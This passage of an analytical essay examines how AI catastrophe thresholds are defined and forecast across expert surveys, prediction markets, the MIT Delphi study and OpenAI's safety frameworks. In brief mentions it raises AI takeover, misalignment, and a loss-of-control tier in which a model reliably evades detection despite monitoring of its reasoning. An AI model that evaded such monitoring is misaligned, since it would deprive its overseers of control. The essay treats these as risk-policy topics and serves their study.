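Finally, a straight line can always be drawn through two points, so the fit is no evidence that the real curve is straight. Suppose the only realistic way for AI to kill a tenth of humanity is to seize power, and an AI that seized power would kill billions. The curve would then drop steeply over the range of deaths that accidents could cause and stay almost flat from perhaps 100,000 deaths to 820 million. The chance of a million deaths would be barely above 2%. Leaving aside the differences in wording, the experts' answers are consistent with any chance between 2% and 62%.

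### What a shallow slope implies

Even with all that uncertainty, events that reach the higher threshold account for nearly all the expected deaths, though they are a small share of the events the experts expect. A 62% chance of an event that kills exactly 50 people amounts to 31 expected deaths, and a 2% chance of one that kills 820 million amounts to 16.4 million.

Larger events contribute more deaths in total than smaller ones when the slope is below 1, and fewer when it is above 1. A slope below 1 means that a tenfold rise in the threshold cuts the number of events by less than a factor of ten, while each event that still counts is about ten times as deadly. At a slope of 0.23, each tenfold band of sizes contributes about six times as many expected deaths as the band below it. Extending any of the three lines up to the whole of humanity would put more than 80% of the expected deaths in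 events that kill at least a tenth of the world's population.

At a slope of 1, every band contributes equally to expected deaths. Britain's safety inspectors drew their line of tolerable risk at that slope. Aaron Clauset's 2018 analysis of wars between states since 1823 implies a slope of about 0.5 for battle deaths, and earlier work by Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch implies about 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. Most expected deaths from war therefore come from the few largest wars, while smaller attacks account for a larger share of expected deaths from terrorism.

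The line through the AI forecasts is shallower than either. Forecasters may have good grounds for that, since an AI takeover has no close parallel in the history of war. But the line would also be shallow if people who think a catastrophe very unlikely write down 1% or 2% because those are the smallest numbers that feel natural.

### Forecasts in the middle of the range

In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety published estimates of the chance that various dangers would each cause more than 1 million direct deaths in any one of the next ten years. Its estimate for AI was 10%.

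Samotsvety's forecast falls within the curve's range of 6% to 15%, but it covers a period that ends about 16 years earlier. LEAP's panelists thought that if a disaster meeting the lower threshold occurred at all, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. If the same timing applied to a million deaths, the curve's range would fall to roughly 3% to 8% by 2035, and Samotsvety's forecast would be slightly above it.

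The causation clause may explain part of the difference. Samotsvety counted an event under every danger that fitted, so an AI-invented biological weapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. One member's estimate of 40% depended on this rule because it included wars fought with AI. The member assumed a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million AI-related deaths if that happened, including deaths in those wars, and a 20% chance if it did not, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. Another member wasn't sure whether a war caused by AI should count under AI.

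The six individual answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined them using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. A simple average would have given 17%. The choice of averaging method therefore changed the headline figure by nearly as much as switching between slow and rapid progress changed the estimate from the curve.

Asking one set of forecasters about more thresholds would test the straight line properly. The Forecasting Research Institute has started to collect such forecasts from AI models, which can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, uses the median of four leading models. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, the median forecast was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the human experts' 2%, although individual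 models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The outlook also covers smaller harms at several levels of severity, but either deaths or damage can meet each threshold, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. It adds up harm from many incidents, so its smaller thresholds lack the single-incident clause in LEAP's. A curve drawn from the outlook's thresholds would therefore measure something different from LEAP's curve.

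There is some reason to take the models seriously, since in July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this success is on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how performance declines on less traditional ones. Whether a tenth of humanity will die by 2100 is a very different question from those on which anyone has checked the models.

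### The same thresholds on prediction platforms

Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about AI malfunctions before 2032. The lower threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the higher is 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, in 2021 dollars. Both questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. They exclude harm that someone ordered an AI to cause and harm from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system.

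In early 2025, the community forecasts were 80% for the lower threshold and 25% for the higher one. Together they implied a 55% chance that AI malfunctions would reach the lower threshold before 2032 but not the higher one, even though a casual reader might think the two thresholds are similar.

These questions give two different slopes, because the death threshold rises tenfold between them and the damage threshold rises 200-fold. The slope is about 0.75 measured by deaths and about 0.32 measured by dollars. Which is right depends on whether forecasters were mostly imagining deaths or damage, and the forecasts don't record that.

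A list of questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) shows that the forecast for the higher threshold had climbed to 40% by October 2025. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of the smaller disaster by 2050 and, if it occurred, a one-in-four chance of its coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, which is much lower than 40%. LEAP's threshold is easier to meet in both deaths and dollars, and its causation clause doesn't require a malfunction, so a single group with consistent beliefs would have given LEAP's event the higher probability. The forecasts are in the opposite order because the two groups' views differ by more than the change in threshold would shift the forecast.

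On Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, users have traded on a similar threshold under the title *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* or 100 lost lives. The question has a fixed exchange rate, with each death counting as $10 million of damage, so 60 deaths and $400 million in losses would be enough together. The AI's decisions, actions or output must lead directly to the harm. In July 2025, the market gave these probabilities:

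| By the end of | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% |
| 2026 | 34% |
| 2027 | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% |
| 2029 | 55% |
| 2030 | 71% |

The figures rise over time, but unevenly. Together, they imply that the chance of a first disaster, if none has happened before, is only 4% in 2029 but 36% in 2030. It is hard to think of a reason for the risk to jump so much in one year. Probably few people were trading on the later dates, and nobody corrected the prices.

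### Answers that contradict each other

In another Manifold series, a user created separate questions about how many people an AI disaster would kill before 2029. In early 2025, the market gave a 55% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 56% chance of at least 10,000. These forecasts contradict each other. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

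An error of one percentage point is small, but the two figures should have been far apart, and the market gave no useful estimate of the difference. Each question had fewer than 15 traders. A trader could have profited by betting on 1,000 deaths and against 10,000, but would have earned only a little play money, years later.

Some forecasts seem to contradict each other only because their questions differ in more than the death toll. Manifold users gave a 32% chance that AI would cause at least 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, which was higher than their forecast for 100,000 deaths before 2029. The million-death question could resolve "yes" on damage alone, and it counted deliberate misuse of AI. The 100,000-death question counted only deaths, and it excluded cases in which an AI followed an authorized person's orders. The extra year may also have raised the first forecast.

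Forecasts of extinction can differ widely even though the threshold stays the same. Two Manifold questions asked whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, and one stood at 13%, more than double the other's 5%. Nobody can collect a winning bet on extinction, so an ordinary market rewards people for betting against it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who created the 13% question, tried to avoid this problem by having it close early and return the stakes, so that traders could profit from price movements in the meantime. Yudkowsky considers extinction by AI very likely, and his question may also have attracted people who agree, which could account for some of the gap. Other markets on extinction by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%, no higher than Yudkowsky's for 2030.

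Metaculus has asked its users about the most severe thresholds in a series of conditional questions. They gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the main cause if it did. Together, these forecasts imply about a 13% chance of an AI catastrophe of at least that size. Users gave a 50% chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, which implies about a 6.6% chance of that outcome. On a separate question, they gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people.

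Raising the threshold from 10% of people dead to 95% increases the death toll about tenfold and halves the probability, a slope of about 0.3, which is close to LEAP's. Going from 95% to near-total extinction adds only about 5% to the number of deaths, yet the probability drops by more than two thirds. A straight line based on death tolls can't reproduce that drop, because the last few hundred million people may be disproportionately hard to kill. These figures are rough. Half of the individual forecasts for the first step fell outside the range of 14% to 52%, and the range for the last conditional step was 15% to 87.5%.

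Asking about the thresholds in stages prevents contradictions like the one on Manifold, since a fraction of 13% can never exceed 13%. Showing all the thresholds together would at least make a contradiction obvious. Metaculus' *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously* proposed five thresholds on one page, from 100 to 1 million deaths before 2050, with the same causation clause for each. In December 2024 it was still waiting for moderator approval. However, people who see five boxes may space their answers evenly down the list without thinking about each one.

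### Telling the threshold from the format

A forecast can change a lot even when the threshold stays the same, so a change in the forecast may not be due to the threshold. In the most striking example, a 2022 experiment, the public's median estimate of the probability of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when people answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike.

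The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. Moving LEAP's threshold from 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity changed the experts' median forecast by a factor of 31.

The experiment varied both the answer scale and the use of examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A percentage scale encourages whole numbers, and someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1 or 5. Odds make it easier to express tiny probabilities. But the examples also suggest what a reasonable answer looks like, so someone who has just read about lightning may put extinction in the same range without further thought. Neither result is better evidence of what the public really believes.

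Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organizers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He said the tournament's own figures might be too high or too low. The institute has since added tests of wording and format to the LEAP surveys.

LEAP has already had trouble with a question's wording. Its first survey asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute's report at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. As *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" and one who thought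 there was a 23% chance of a unanimous vote for it could both answer 23. The institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Anyone who used the 23% to combine the harm forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one figure would repeat the mistake, because they would be weighting the forecasts by a predicted vote share instead of a probability.

Format probably distorts the low estimates in the LEAP comparison more than the high ones. An answer of 62% is in the middle of the scale, where people are used to percentages and have plenty of room on either side. Answers of 2%, and especially 0.08%, are in the range where the public's answers were very unstable. Experts and superforecasters may well be steadier, but nobody knows by how much.

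If the format made the experts' 2% ten times too high, correcting it would raise the slope of the curve from 0.23 to 0.37 and lower the implied chance of a million deaths from 9% to about 2.4%. The largest events would still dominate the expected deaths. They would stop dominating at a slope of 1, which would require the experts to have put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050 at about 1 in 17 million. That is far below 2%, but very close to the public's answer about extinction when the institute asked for odds.

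## What happens when deaths, dollars and lost freedoms are put on one scale?

A definition that can be met by any one of several harms implies an exchange rate between them, even if nobody meant to set one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the MIT expert study, counts more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which works out to $100,000 per death. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold in other definitions gives very different rates.

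| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death | Deaths that match the damage at $13.7 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | 7,300 |
| New York's original bill | 100 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $10 million | 73 |
| California's law | 50 (or serious injuries) | $1 billion | $20 million | 73 |
| OpenAI's safety framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million | 15,000 or more |
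| LEAP's lower threshold | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | 7,300 |

The $13.7 million in the last column is the US Department of Transportation's 2024 value of a statistical life, which the department uses to weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. It reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

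The rates in the two state texts are close to the official value. MIT's rate is less than a hundredth of it, and LEAP's is almost 150 times as high. The MIT study's worldwide coverage could explain only part of its low rate. People in poorer countries have less money to spend on avoiding risks, but average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American level, so scaling the official value in proportion would give roughly $2 million, twenty times MIT's rate.

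These rates affect which criterion an event meets first, but they don't show what anyone thinks a life is worth, because each number was probably chosen separately. Hurricane Katrina killed about 1,400 people in 2005 and did about $125 billion in damage, or roughly $90 million per death. An AI disaster of that size would meet MIT's definition on damage alone, with only about 1/700 of the required deaths. If deaths and damage rose in proportion, it would reach LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths when the damage was only about $4.5 billion.

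Most of the probability comes from whichever criterion is easier to meet. It is hard to imagine a disaster that kills a million people and costs less than $100 billion, so MIT's death criterion adds almost nothing to its dollar criterion. If experts applied the definition literally, they were forecasting a $100 billion loss, apart from intangible harms. In LEAP's definition both criteria matter, because a plane crash could kill 50 people with little financial damage and a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

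### How the MIT study measured severity

The researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, answered from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

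For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a world that takes pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The rubric described every level for ten kinds of harm, including these four:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
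|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million |
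| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million, or widespread surveillance |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Authoritarian lock-in, or democracy collapsing worldwide | A state that watches everyone, or the end of privacy worldwide |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones.

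| Risk | Catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with precautions, making five risks in all. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

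Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% line as a reference point for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the rubric could move some risks across it. Sampling error could do the same, since the 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions that the 18 probabilities can't be added up because the categories overlap. For example, an AI model that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

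### Uneven steps in the rubric

The rubric's exchange rate between deaths and dollars changes with the level of harm. Substantial harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, and severe harm starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both thresholds imply $1 million per death. Catastrophic harm starts at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which implies only $10,000 per death. At $1 million per death, the dollar threshold for catastrophic harm would be $1 trillion.

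The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion is real, not a misprint, and the table has the same gap for property damage. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but six experts who tested a draft of the survey found this too low. Some risks are already estimated to cause more damage than that each year, and other research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. The researchers raised the bottom of the catastrophic level without raising the top of the severe one. They acknowledge that a $50 billion loss fits neither level, and say a sixth level would have made the survey harder to complete. Extending the severe level to $100 billion would have closed the gap without a sixth level.

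One expert asked which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Rounding up effectively set the threshold at $10 billion, while rounding down set it at $100 billion. The published averages combine whatever choices the experts made.

Some of the descriptions don't match their numbers either. The rubric calls a loss of $100 billion "economic collapse", though that is about 0.1% of yearly world output. It also rates a data breach affecting just over a million people as severe, the same level as an event that kills 500,000.

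### Which harm did the experts have in mind?

Some experts argued that AI had already crossed the financial threshold even after it was raised to $100 billion. One divided the $100 billion by the five years of the forecast and concluded that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year. Another made the same argument about AI-assisted scams. Experts could add up small losses because the rubric doesn't require the damage to come from a single incident. If all cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, the estimate that Anterola and colleagues adopt, it will cost $2.5 trillion over five years, and AI would need to cause only 4% of that to reach the catastrophic level.

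Most experts can't have read the definition this way, or the average for weapons and cyberattacks would be close to 100%. But the study reports means, so a minority can have a large effect on the published figure. If eight of the 84 experts in this area had answered 100%, the other 76 would need to average only about 13% to produce the published 21%.

Another expert calculated that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. That loss would count as catastrophic, even though it could happen in a future that is good for most people. The rubric doesn't say whether to subtract AI's benefits from its harms.

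Deaths have the same problem. One expert described a statistical estimate of kidney function that works badly for some groups of patients and makes them less likely to receive a transplant. Dozens or hundreds may die each year as a result. But if the alternative is a blood test that the patients' insurance won't cover, these patients might be no better off without the estimate. The expert asked whether to count all the deaths or only those that the alternative would have prevented.

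Experts who rated the same risk sometimes had different harms in mind. For power centralization, one worried about governments buying data from AI companies for surveillance. Another, who rated the risk "severe", described large AI companies squeezing out new ones such as Safe Superintelligence and estimated the losses to investors and creditors. For disinformation, one expert used the democracy column and another cited deaths in the war in Ukraine. Saeri and colleagues selected these comments as examples, so the comments don't show how common each interpretation was. They acknowledge that experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easier to quantify.

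The dollar criterion also complicates comparisons with other forecasts. According to the paper, forecasting tournaments gave only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they required 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. On the curve through LEAP's forecasts, an 800-fold change in the death toll changes the expected number of events by a factor of about five, which would raise 0.35% only to around 1.6%. The different death thresholds therefore probably explain only part of the difference. The dollar criterion and the choice of experts likely explain much of the rest.

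### What happened to the "or" in public accounts

Some summaries of the study omit the dollar criterion or mention it late. Axios first reported a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that "could kill millions", and gave the full definition further down. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported a 20% chance that AI would harm humanity or cause a million deaths, and didn't mention money. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* included all three alternatives in its first paragraph.

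MIT's own publicity was not always more precise. The top takeaway on MIT's page about the study gives the "18 of 24" result without defining catastrophe, although the page defines it lower down. MIT Sloan kept the deaths and dollars but replaced the intangible harms with "comparable harms", even though the researchers were unsure whether they were comparable.

Two of the news reports also misread the percentages. The 21.5% is an average probability of catastrophe, and every expert on the panel could have given that answer. International Business Times treated it as a share of experts, writing in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The five risks that Axios said stood out for their higher probabilities were the five with the highest average severity. Misalignment, at about 17%, and governance failure, at about 14%, both had a higher probability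 of catastrophe than false information, which was in the top five.

### A scale that starts from deaths

A severity scale can avoid a shifting exchange rate by measuring every harm in a single unit. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) defines its six Harm Severity Levels in deaths and converts other harms into that unit. The paper adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents.

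The scale's boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The first boundary is 21 deaths, the next is 21 × 34 = 714, and the one after that is 714 × 55 = 39,270. The growing steps are meant to reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society, and the starting point was chosen to give practical sizes. The boundaries were then rounded, and the deaths were converted into equivalent amounts of other harms.

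| Level | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death | People out of work for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1+ | $10 million+ | $10 million | 300+ |
| 2. Tragic | 20+ | $200 million+ | $10 million | 6,000+ |
| 3. Severe | 700+ | $7 billion+ | $10 million | 200,000+ |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | $1 million | 12 million+ |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | $10 million | 15,000+ |
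| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | $0.8 million | Most of humanity cannot earn enough to live |

Four of the six levels use $10 million per death, close to the official American value. The dollar figure for level 4 is probably missing a zero, since 40,000 deaths at $10 million each would be $400 billion. The paper also places losses equivalent to $500 billion at level 4 in a separate example, which supports this. The same rate would give $5,000 trillion at level 6, far more than the world's private wealth, so the authors may have lowered that figure deliberately.

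The table's figure of 15,000 people out of work for level 5 must be a mistake, because level 4 requires 12 million. Most of the table treats about 300 people out of work for a year as equivalent to one death. At that rate, level 5 would require about 1 billion people out of work. Anyone who used the printed figure would put a large company's layoffs at the same level as the Second World War, which the paper gives as an example of level 5.

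These errors are easy to find because the scale has a stated rule. The fixed rate may be wrong, but a critic who thinks $10 million is too low can change it and recalculate the table. The scale can also rate the same harm much lower than MIT's does. A million engineers out of work for a year would reach level 3 of 6, well below the 12 million needed for level 4, but their lost wages would reach the top level of MIT's scale.

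The table has no row for rights, privacy or democracy. The closest row is social disruption, which covers riots, martial law and the breakdown of governments. A separate table of examples puts "unprecedented levels of social control and oppression" at level 5, the same level as 3.5 million to 500 million deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues don't explain how they equated oppression with that many deaths.

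### Should anyone convert lost rights into deaths?

Leaving lost rights out of a threshold gives them a value of zero. The MIT rubric includes them, but it puts a permanent world dictatorship at the same level as 1 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths or more. If they had stated an exchange rate at the start, experts could have challenged it before rating the risks.

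Health economists already compare illness with death by counting years of life and giving less weight to years in poor health. The same method could apply to oppression. Suppose a regime rules 100 million people for 50 years and makes each year of their lives 5% less valuable. The total loss is 100 million × 50 × 0.05 = 250 million years of life. If a typical death means losing 40 years of life, this equals about 6 million deaths.

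The main objection is that the 5% is invented. Using 1% instead would give about 1 million deaths, and using 20% would give 25 million. The length of the regime matters even more. If it ruled 8 billion people for 1,000 years and took away 1% of the value of each year, the loss would equal 2 billion deaths. If the regime never ended, the total would have no limit. Readers given a precise-looking number of deaths would not see how much of it came from guesses about the percentage and the duration.

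It is also unclear how to measure the percentage. People can adapt to oppression, and a regime that controls the news may persuade them that life is good. If they rated their lives as highly as people in free countries do, a well-being survey would show no loss, even though they could not remove their rulers or correct a disastrous policy. Part of the harm is the greater risk of later disasters such as famines and purges, so counting deaths from those disasters separately would count the same harm twice.

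An exchange rate can also justify giving up rights. A permanent surveillance state that prevented a pandemic from killing 2 million people would count as an improvement if authoritarian lock-in were equated with 1 million deaths, but not if it were equated with 100 million. People who see rights as limits on what governments may do to save lives would reject both calculations. They could still agree that lock-in belongs in a definition of catastrophe, because listing outcomes as unacceptable doesn't imply that they are equally bad.

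Even a rubric with ten kinds of harm can miss things that experts care about. When the MIT researchers asked all 272 experts to choose their top three concerns, overreliance on AI ranked 8th out of 24, but it ranked 20th by rated severity. The researchers suggest that the rubric may not fully capture what worries people about overreliance. The two rankings also came from different groups, because only people with relevant expertise rated severity. The rubric had no column for possible harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the one for human rights. Many found this difficult, and the researchers left the results out of the study's main figures.

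Forecasters could avoid converting harms to a single scale by giving a separate probability for each kind of harm. This would take much more work, since an MIT participant who rated five risks in two scenarios would have had to fill in 100 distributions instead of 10. An easier option would be to ask each expert which kind of harm made up most of their probability of catastrophe. The answers would show whether the 18% for power centralization mostly reflects authoritarian lock-in or large financial losses.

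Policymakers with separate forecasts would still have to compare the harms, but they might not need an exact exchange rate. If a government can afford to eliminate only one of two risks, a 5% chance of lock-in or a 5% chance of a million deaths, it only has to decide which outcome is worse. If the chance of lock-in is 2%, it has to decide whether lock-in is more than two and a half times as bad. Someone who thinks lock-in is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as a million deaths can answer yes without choosing an exact number.

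## How do AI companies define severe harm, and what does the definition switch on?

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangers they watch for and what they will do when a model becomes capable enough to cause them. The harm threshold is often in a footnote. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

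OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm, which includes the deaths of thousands of people, to narrow down the scenarios it plans for. Those scenarios determine which abilities it tests for, and a model that has one of those abilities needs extra safeguards even if no such harm has occurred.

### From a death toll to a safeguard

OpenAI tracks an area of ability closely only if the area creates a risk that meets five criteria:

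- Plausible: someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm.
- Measurable: tests can track the abilities that would make the harm possible.
- Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet the definition.
- Net new: the same kind of attacker could not do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could stop it from following.

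Even when a harm is large enough to count as severe, OpenAI would not set a capability threshold for it unless AI added something new. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, which is within OpenAI's range for severe harm, but the hijackers carried them out without AI. A chatbot that helped someone repeat the plot by looking up flight schedules would add nothing new, so OpenAI would not set a threshold for it.

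In 2025, three areas met all five criteria. OpenAI gave each two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without people |
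| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or invents and executes new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a very good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months |

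A High rating in any area requires strong security controls, such as protections against theft of the model. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before staff use the model on a large scale. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

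The thresholds in the table follow only loosely from the definition of severe harm. For a new biological weapon, OpenAI mentions "millions of deaths", but it gives no figure for the known weapons that a novice might make. Some of those could kill far fewer than thousands of people. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed 14 people and severely injured about 50, though thousands went to hospital. A model that could guide a novice through making sarin would presumably be rated High, even though the Tokyo attack did not reach OpenAI's harm threshold. That rating seems reasonable, since the cult's sarin was impure and a better-made batch could have killed many more.

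Self-improvement is even further from a count of deaths, because an AI model doesn't directly kill anyone by doing research. OpenAI tracks this ability because very fast progress could produce new dangers before the company noticed them or knew how to control them. No number of deaths or dollars explains why the limit is a fivefold speedup rather than threefold or tenfold.

The final step is also a matter of judgment. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do, with advice from a group of senior staff. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if it can confirm that a rival has released an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. The same model could therefore need different safeguards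 under the same harm threshold, depending on what other companies have released.

### Why thousands of deaths?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined "catastrophic risk" more vaguely, as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". Someone could have argued that 60 deaths were "many". The 2025 version replaced "many individuals" with "thousands of people" and kept the dollar figure.

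OpenAI's one stated reason for its high threshold is to make sure "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and it says its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel lend this some support, since nearly all the deaths they imply come from the largest events. But the same reasoning would equally support a threshold of a million deaths, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI set the threshold at thousands. Britain's Health and Safety Executive could at least trace its limit for 50-death accidents to a study of a real industrial area.

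The capability thresholds also changed between 2023 and 2025, becoming much easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder to reach in biology. In 2023, a Critical cyber model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In biology, a model that let *anyone* make a known weapon was Critical in 2023, but the 2025 version dropped that criterion. The dollar figure stayed the same, so comparing only the harm definitions would miss both changes.

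### A second, lower threshold

In May 2026, OpenAI published another framework alongside the first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The severe harms it covers include "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident, if a model would materially contribute to them. (California also counts serious injuries. This sentence leaves them out, but the framework separately covers everything that the state's law calls a catastrophic risk.)

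| OpenAI document | People | Money | From a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, 2023 | "Many" killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not required |
| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not required |
| Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Required |

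OpenAI did not intend the new definition to replace the old one. OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new framework. It also notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the legal harm threshold is at least 40 times lower in deaths and 200 times lower in dollars. The capability thresholds hardly differ, although one would expect the legal ones to be lower too, because a weaker model is enough to contribute to a smaller disaster. The legal framework has three tiers for most of the dangers it covers. In biology and chemistry, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of High and Critical. In cybersecurity, Tier 3 repeats Critical and Tier 2 repeats most of High. The one notable addition to Tier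 2 is that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which narrows the tier if it changes anything.

The old capability thresholds may already have been low enough. This is plausible in biology because a novice who can make a weapon that kills thousands can also make one that kills 60, and nobody has a test that distinguishes the two abilities.

In 2024, criminals used a stolen password to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, through a portal without two-factor authentication. Its parent company put the cost at about $3 billion. That is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold but about three times the legal one, if lost business and recovery costs count as property losses. The attack needed no new technique. Under the legal framework, a model in Tier 1, the lowest tier, may already give "material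 technical assistance" to live attacks that use known methods, so a model could contribute to a $3 billion attack and still be in Tier 1.

OpenAI could reply that the tiers are only part of its assessment. Before it deploys a model, it also considers how large and how likely the remaining harm is, and it withholds the model if the risk is too high. A lower harm threshold might make this judgment stricter, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish the level of risk it accepts.

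The legal framework contains new tiers for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do the work of an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI hasn't yet worked out tiers. OpenAI added both categories because the law and the European code require them, and it would have needed them even if the legal threshold had been thousands of deaths.

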